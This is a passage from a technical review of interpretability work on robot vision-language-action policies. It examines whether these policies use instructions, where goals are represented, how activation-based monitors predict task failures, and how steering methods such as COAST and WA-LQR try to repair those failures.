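| Goal | 93.2% | 5.8% | 98.8% | 10% |
| Object | 87.6% | 31.6% | 98.8% | 60% |
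| Spatial | 92.8% | 55.0% | 95.6% | 48% |

All ten tasks in the Goal suite take place in the same scene, so a policy can't identify the task without an instruction. Picking one of the ten at random would give π0.5 a success rate of about 9%. In the other suites, the scene often reveals the task.

Success without an instruction shows that the policy didn't need one. Failure is harder to interpret, because no demonstration had an empty instruction and the policy may simply be confused. A wrong instruction is a better test, since the words are familiar. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 the instruction for another task in the Goal suite, success at the original task fell from 91.5% to 0.0% without any injection. The words clearly change what the robot does there. (This also means that loss of success in injected runs with a changed instruction can't be attributed to the injection.)

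Fei and colleagues found the opposite in scenes that suggest a particular task. When they changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", which was in the same scene, the robots almost never succeeded at the new task and tended to carry out the old one. In another test, Grant and colleagues found that changing only the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up in any of three suites. The Spatial test had only 60 rollouts and came close to significance (p = 0.067), so a modest effect there is still possible.

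The paper's conclusions have changed considerably. In an earlier abstract for ICLR 2026, Grant and colleagues stated that "vision completely dominates language" and that policies did as well with empty instructions as with normal ones. Their evidence was that the difference was not statistically significant, which is weak support for equality. That version covered three models and about 25,000 rollouts. A later version covers six models and over 420,000 rollouts, and makes the narrower claim that four of the five models that take instructions give them less weight than vision when the scene alone identifies the goal.

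Two other results in the early abstract now look weaker. A probe identified the category of instruction from π0.5's activations with 99.3% accuracy, and the abstract concluded that the policy reads the instruction without using it. But the instruction is an input to the backbone, so the probe may only be recovering that input. The abstract also reported that injecting "visual" activations into a run with an empty instruction restored nearly identical actions. If those activations came from a run with the correct instruction, they could have carried information about the goal as well as the image.

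### Goals in the backbone, movements in the expert

Grant and colleagues propose that π0.5's backbone selects the goal and its action expert produces the movement. When they injected another task's activations into the expert, the arm reached for the wrong places. When they injected them into the backbone, the arm stalled until time ran out. It could have stalled because the robot had no goal, but also because the expert received contradictory input.

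Grant and colleagues' probes don't support a clear division between the backbone and the expert either. They identified the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from the backbone and 66.4% from the expert, a fairly small gap. They predicted the robot's physical state with an $R^2$ of 0.45 from the expert and about 0 from the backbone, but Buurmeijer and colleagues had recovered the gripper's position from the backbone with an $R^2$ of at least 0.81.

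Grant and colleagues found stronger evidence for the backbone's role by replacing the instruction with filler words and then putting the goal back. In π0.5, they did this by adding a single direction at layer 2 of the backbone. In the other models, they added the average difference between the real instruction and the filler, separately for each position. The table gives the number of rollouts that completed the chosen Goal-suite task.

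| Condition | π0.5 | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 139/150 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and edit for the chosen task | 113/150 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler and random edit | 6/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and edit for another task | 2/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

In π0.5, everything after layer 2 of the backbone could still process the current images, and the robot completed the task. It can't have been replaying recorded commands, as it could with injection at the end of the expert. The edit had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate expert, so the finding doesn't extend to every design.

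The researchers tested the edits in the same scenes they came from, with no real instruction competing with them. A harder test would be to move the objects, give the robot an instruction for one task and the edit for another, and record which object it reached for and where.

### Old coordinates in a live scene

An experiment on π0 comes close to that test. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Quanyi Li (2025) extracted a "text latent" for each task, a set of internal activations that carries the task's context. Blending the text latents of two trained tasks let π0 combine the grasp from one with the placement from the other, a combination it had never seen in training. Without such blending, none of the other VLAs Li tested succeeded in more than 21% of these tasks, although each had learned to reach both locations.

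This is evidence that π0 can do more than repeat whole trajectories. It can recombine parts of tasks, even if an ordinary instruction doesn't make it do so.

But the parts seem to include fixed locations. In one test, Li put a basket where the stove had stood during training and used the text latent for placing something on the stove. The robot put the object in the basket instead of on the stove, so the policy had apparently linked "on the stove" to a fixed place on the table. The intervention supplied the task, but the policy still received live images showing where the stove was. This test is therefore better evidence of coordinate binding than the 50 trials on the UR10e, at least for this checkpoint of π0.

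### Keeping the instruction after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a few scenes does little to preserve the language ability of a policy's backbone. One remedy is CAST, which Grant and colleagues cite. It adds counterfactual instructions to robot recordings, so the same scene can be paired with different instructions.

Another approach is to separate instruction processing from movement. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* keeps its vision-language model frozen and uses a high-level planner to handle the instruction, so different phrasings never reach the action expert. It scores 18.3 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than OTTER, a policy of similar size and design. It still adapts poorly to new object positions, which the paper attributes to the action expert.

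Other recent policies show a similar pattern. *StellaVLA* (2026), which receives a structured demonstration of the task as extra input, beats its baseline by 8.3 points when the instruction is rephrased but by only 0.1 points when the layout changes. The paper attributes the small gain to positions in the demonstration no longer matching the scene. *ΔWAM* (2026), a world action model, reaches 87.8% overall and 91.2% with rephrased instructions, but its developers say their method doesn't by itself solve large scene rearrangements.

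A high score on rephrased instructions is weak evidence that a policy follows them. LIBERO-Plus changes the wording but not the task, so a policy that ignores language passes. Fei and colleagues suspected that OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring language when it lost only 15.6 points under rephrasing. When they removed the instruction, its success on the Object suite hardly changed. To show that a policy follows instructions, developers need to change the requested object and keep the scene the same.

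Researchers disagree about which part of the policy fine-tuning damages. According to Grant and colleagues, a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned π0.5 failed on a real arm when objects moved, and attributed the failure to drift in the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues place the fault later, in the action pathway, because their probes could still decode the category of instruction with 99.3% accuracy. But that result doesn't show that the network encodes where a moved object is. Testing a probe for the object's position on a fine-tuned policy after the object has moved could help decide between the two explanations. If the probe gave the new position while the arm went to the old one, the fault would lie after the encoder.

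## Predicting and repairing failures from internal activity

If a policy's activations differ between successful and failed rollouts, a monitor could use them to stop the robot before it fails, or an edit could move them towards their values in successful rollouts. Both methods can work without anyone understanding the activations, so researchers have to compare the monitor with a black-box monitor, and the edit with a random edit of the same size.

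### Scoring a rollout as it runs

A failure monitor computes a score $s_t$ from the activations at each time step and raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold $h$:

$$t_{\text{det}} = \min\{t : s_t \ge h\}$$

*SAFE* (2025) reads the final layer of a VLA, just before the model turns its vectors into an action, and combines them into one embedding $e_t$. One version feeds the embeddings to an LSTM. The other scores each step with a small network $g$ and adds up the results:

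$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_i))$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum can only grow. A healthy rollout that adds 0.1 per step reaches a score of 10 after 100 steps, and a failing one that adds 0.5 per step reaches the same score after 20. With a fixed threshold, this monitor would partly measure how long the robot has been working.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed rollouts. It measures how far the last layer's activation $x$ lies from the fine-tuning data, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

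$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The distance divides each deviation by the standard deviation along its direction, so a deviation of 2 counts as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 4 and as 4 where it is 0.5. The method also checks whether overlapping action chunks agree, which requires only the policy's outputs. The distance can reveal a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, but it may also increase because of a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth.

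Lowering a monitor's threshold brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and interrupts 10% of successes. If half of all rollouts fail, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if one in 50 fails, only 16% of them are correct.

### Alarms before the failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a monitor to give early warning of failures. The monitor takes the vectors at one backbone layer of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 and averages those for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately. An LSTM reads the three averages over time. Each failed rollout has a labeled onset, the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck.

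One paper argues that a monitor trained on frames after the onset of a failure learns what a failed scene looks like, such as a mug on its side, instead of what leads up to the failure. Training on the frames before the onset improved early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the strongest learned baseline, measured by the area under the early-detection curve. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step.

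Earlier detectors guaranteed a limit on false alarms only, which a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy. Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that also catches enough failures before their onset. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it should satisfy

$$\text{FPR}(h) \le \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h) \ge \beta,$$

where FPR is the share of successes with an alarm and $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ is the share of failures with an alarm by the onset. Both targets held in every run for which the method certified a threshold, against 57% to 71% of runs for the baselines. The guarantee assumes that new rollouts resemble those used for calibration. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, which is much better than the baselines' 0% to 21% but no longer a guarantee.

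These gains come from better labels and calibration, and the LSTM treats the activations as a black box. The monitor also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, and its top-three accuracy on unseen tasks was up to 44% higher than that of a majority baseline. Podolinsky and colleagues report that using the alarms to trigger steering can raise success on a real robot. Comparing this with the same steering triggered equally often at random moments would show how much the timing contributes.

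### Alarms from named features

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built MIND, a monitor that uses only named features as inputs. They trained SAEs on each position separately, without averaging. A feature gets a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", if that concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name must also pass this test on held-out episodes.

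On OpenVLA, some feature names remained accurate even on a task not used in any part of the method, while features from an untrained copy of the model received no names. Averaging may therefore be one reason Swann and colleagues found so few general features. However, the naming rule is lenient in that a named feature needs to be active in only 5% of the cases where its concept is true.

For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. In the basic version, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so each feature's contribution can be read from the sum. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold for three consecutive frames.

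The baseline applies the same procedure to the full activations. The table compares the two by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance level).

| Policy and test | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial / Object / Goal | 1.00 / 0.89 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.91 / 0.92 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
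| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Named features predict failures about as accurately as the full activations do. On π0.5 in simulation, the named features caught 99% of 77 failures, and the full activations caught 95%. In 88 successes, the named features gave about three false alarms and the full activations about five.

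The alarms on π0.5 also came a median of 10 steps after the failure onset, so they detected failures rather than predicting them. Alarms based on the full activations took 25 steps, and a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has outlasted 95% of the successful ones took 158. In simulation, failed attempts run until time is up, so the monitor gets plenty of evidence. On OpenVLA, about 65% of the frames in failed attempts came after the onset. On the real arm, where an operator stopped the robot within about two seconds, 9% to 14% did, and the confidence intervals of both monitors included chance. The best of several variants caught 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid, with one false alarm in eight successes. The LingBot-VLA results are low partly because the monitors saw only the opening frames.

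Very early alarms are ambiguous. On two OpenVLA suites, 29% to 38% of the full-activation monitor's alarms came before the onset. Podolinsky and colleagues would count these as early detections, but Ahmed and colleagues count them against the monitor, because it may be reacting to incidental differences between episodes. If a policy usually fails when the bowl is on the left, for example, a monitor can predict failure from the bowl's position before the arm has moved. Running the policy many times on the same layout with different noise would show whether the monitor can distinguish failures from successes when the layout doesn't change.

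Ahmed and colleagues did not compare MIND with detectors that use only actions or images, such as STAC (2024), which checks the consistency of action chunks. A gripper that has closed on nothing is also easy to recognize from the position of its fingers, so it is unclear how much of MIND's accuracy requires access to the policy's internals.

Named features should be most useful for diagnosing failures. After an alarm, a language model turns the record into a short note, such as "the policy decided to close the gripper before it represented the bowl as near." The notes identified the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 failures with the real pot and lid. An inactive feature is also weak evidence that the policy failed to represent a concept, because linear probes on the real arm found every concept in the activations, including those without a named SAE feature.

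A named feature also can't always be used to correct the movement. On OpenVLA, clamping one feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts, while random directions of equal size had almost no effect. On π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement along $+x$ had the opposite effect, reducing the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were clamped. Jeong and colleagues found the same problem with their height probe, and here it also affected directions from supervised probes.

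### Gating activations with conceptors

COAST, the method that Miao and colleagues introduced in May 2026, derives its edit from the spread of activations in successful and failed rollouts. For each task, they collected 15 rollouts and recorded the residual stream at one layer of the action expert, averaged over the action positions. They subtracted the mean from the successful set and computed its covariance $R$. The conceptor is the matrix

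$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

where the aperture $\alpha$ sets how much variance a direction needs in order to pass. A direction with variance $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$, which is near 1 for large variances and near 0 for small ones. The failed set gives a second conceptor, and the two combine into one that favours directions prominent in successes but not in failures:

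$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big(C_s^{-1} + (I - C_f)^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}$$

At every denoising step, the gate replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = \big[(1-\beta) I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\big]\,h$$

Suppose the activations have two dimensions that vary independently, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$:

| | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in successes | 9 | 4 |
| Variance in failures | 9 | 0.25 |
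| Success conceptor | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Failure conceptor | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Combined conceptor | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Gate | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The gate turns the activation (3, 2) into (2.19, 1.80). It shrinks the first number more because that dimension varies just as much in failures as in successes.

Both numbers shrink, so "steering towards success" is a loose description. The gate never adds anything, and the method subtracts each set's mean, which removes any difference between the average success and the average failure. The combined conceptor keeps only about 1% of the layer's 1,024 dimensions. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the gate therefore multiplies nearly everything by about 0.9. The next layer normalizes its input, which would cancel a uniform reduction, but whatever later layers add to the residual stream would be about 11% larger relative to the existing activation. A simple control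 would be to multiply the whole activation by 0.9.

The table gives average success for the best of three COAST variants. MetaWorld is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa simulates kitchens with changing layouts.

| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 43% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 62% | 84% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 82% |
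| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 56% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 46% |

The average gain is about 20 percentage points, so the "20%" in the paper's abstract is an absolute gain. The abstract also describes the 40% gain on real robots as absolute. That result comes from three tasks with 15 trials each. A gain of that size is well beyond chance, but the robot comparison does not include a random gate or any other steering method.

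The largest simulated gains come from partly trained policies. Fully trained policies rarely fail on LIBERO and MetaWorld, so Miao and colleagues used early checkpoints there, such as a π0.5 trained for 2,000 of 30,000 steps on LIBERO. On RoboCasa, where the checkpoints were fully trained, gains were 14 to 16 points.

It is also unclear whether the test data were new. The paper reports 30 new rollouts per task, but all 30 of the COAST success rates it lists for π0.5 on LIBERO are multiples of 1/15. With 30 rollouts per task, about half the rates should fall between those multiples. The unsteered success rate of 43% also equals the rate in the rollouts used for fitting (65 of 150). If the steered results come from the rollouts used to choose the settings, selection has inflated them. For example, if nine settings each had a true success rate of 40% and were tested on 15 rollouts, the highest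 of the nine scores would average 59%.

### Comparing COAST with a random gate

COAST's gains seem to depend on the directions along which it shrinks activations. Miao and colleagues compared it with random gates that shrink activations by the same set of factors but along random directions. Over 26 MetaWorld tasks, the random gate lowered π0.5's average success by 3 points, while COAST raised it by 22. On RoboCasa, the random gate lowered GR00T N1.5's success by about 2 points, while COAST raised it by 16.

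The results on individual tasks are less clear. On the ten of 26 tasks that the paper reports separately, the random gate raised average success from 36% to 61%, compared with 79% for COAST. More than half of COAST's gain on these mostly difficult tasks therefore came from a generic edit or from picking the best setting for each task. Given its overall average, the random gate must have lowered success on the other 16 tasks by about 20 points. Much of COAST's advantage may be that it does less damage on tasks where the policy already works.

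The researchers tested whether a gate fitted on one task helps on another. They report that many transferred gates work as well as a task's own gate, and that transfer works better when failures in the two tasks occupy similar directions (a correlation of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa). But several of the listed gains are impossible given the baselines in the main results. For example, one gate is listed as adding 80 points to a task with a 60% baseline, which would put it above 100%. The evidence for transfer is weak until someone resolves this discrepancy.

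### Fine-tuning selected attention heads

Changing a policy's weights can also repair it, but it is easy to overfit to a few rollouts. When Miao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 separately for each task on its own successful rollouts, average success fell on all three benchmarks, by 3 to 16 points. Mitra and colleagues (2025) fine-tune only the attention heads that matter for the task. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which determine which positions exchange information.

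Finding the relevant heads requires interpreting the policy, but training fewer parameters reduces overfitting whichever heads are chosen. A fair control would therefore fine-tune the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Testing the policy on its other tasks afterwards would show whether the selected heads were specific to the new task.

### Steering world action models

Hong and colleagues studied three world action models, which predict future images along with actions, on LIBERO after turning the camera, moving the gripper's starting position or adding noise to the images. They recorded the models' activations with and without each disturbance and projected them onto three dimensions. A plane often separated the two sets well in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but rarely in LingBot-VA.

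The simplest repair adds the average difference between clean and disturbed activations at a fixed strength. Their own method, WA-LQR, instead treats the network's layers like the time steps of a moving system. It describes the activation's deviation from its target by a short vector $\delta_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, approximates each layer as linear, and chooses the pushes $u_\ell$ that minimize a combined cost:

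$$\sum_{\ell}\big(\delta_\ell^\top Q\,\delta_\ell + u_\ell^\top R\,u_\ell\big), \qquad \delta_{\ell+1} = A_\ell\,\delta_\ell + B_\ell\,u_\ell$$

$Q$ penalizes deviation from the target and $R$ penalizes large pushes (here $R$ is not a covariance). If the activation is a single number and one layer passes it on unchanged, the method minimizes $q(\delta+u)^2 + ru^2$, where $\delta$ is the deviation and $u$ is the push. This gives $u = -q\delta/(q+r)$, so an activation already at its target gets no push. For a deviation of 4, the push is −2 if $q = r$ and −1 if $r = 3q$.

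| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed push | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
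| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 41% is measured in percentage points and comes from the fixed push, not from optimal control. WA-LQR's gains on Cosmos-Policy for the camera and gripper are just over twice their standard errors.

The edits carry over to other tasks. On tasks other than the one that supplied the directions, WA-LQR raised Cosmos-Policy's averages by 10 points for the camera, 11 for the gripper and 31 for noise. However, Hong and colleagues chose these tasks because their activations resembled the source task's, and they know of no interpretable way to predict which tasks will share a representation.

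The interpretation was somewhat useful here, since poor separation correctly predicted that LingBot-VA would be hard to steer. But LingBot-VA's tasks were grouped by patterns found in Cosmos-Policy, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The main comparisons also lack random directions of equal size. For image noise, an even simpler baseline would be smoothing the image before the policy receives it.

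### Features that anticipate the future

In June 2026, *Beyond Task Success* compared SAE features in four world action models and three VLAs. Its classifier distinguishes memorized features, reactive features (tied to the current situation) and predictive features (related to later images or actions). The table gives the share of active features labelled predictive.

| Model | Current images | Predicted future | Actions |
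|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 17.0% | 53.2% | 4.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 13.2% | 16.9% | 59.8% |
| FastWAM | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 2.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| π0.5 | 1.2% | none | 0.8% |
| π0 | 0.8% | none | 0.5% |
| X-VLA | 0.3% | none | 0.9% |

The first four are the world action models. Their results in the middle column are expected, because activations trained to represent future images should resemble them. The other columns are a fairer comparison, but their percentages can also mislead because the number of active features varies so much between models. VLA-JEPA's 59.8% is about 55 of 92 active features, while π0.5's 1.2% is about 61 of 5,108. The labels also depend heavily on the procedure. This study labeled 64% of the features for π0.5's current images as memorized, whereas Swann and colleagues labeled 97% of the features in its backbone that way.

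The world action models generally moved the target object more directly and disturbed other objects less, and the paper suggests that predictive features help explain this. It calls the evidence associative because the models also differ in architecture and training. LingBot-VA has by far the largest share of predictive features in its predicted-future activations, yet it was the model that Hong and colleagues could hardly steer. To test whether its behaviour depends on these features, researchers could delete them during rollouts and compare the effect with deleting the same number of reactive features of similar strength.
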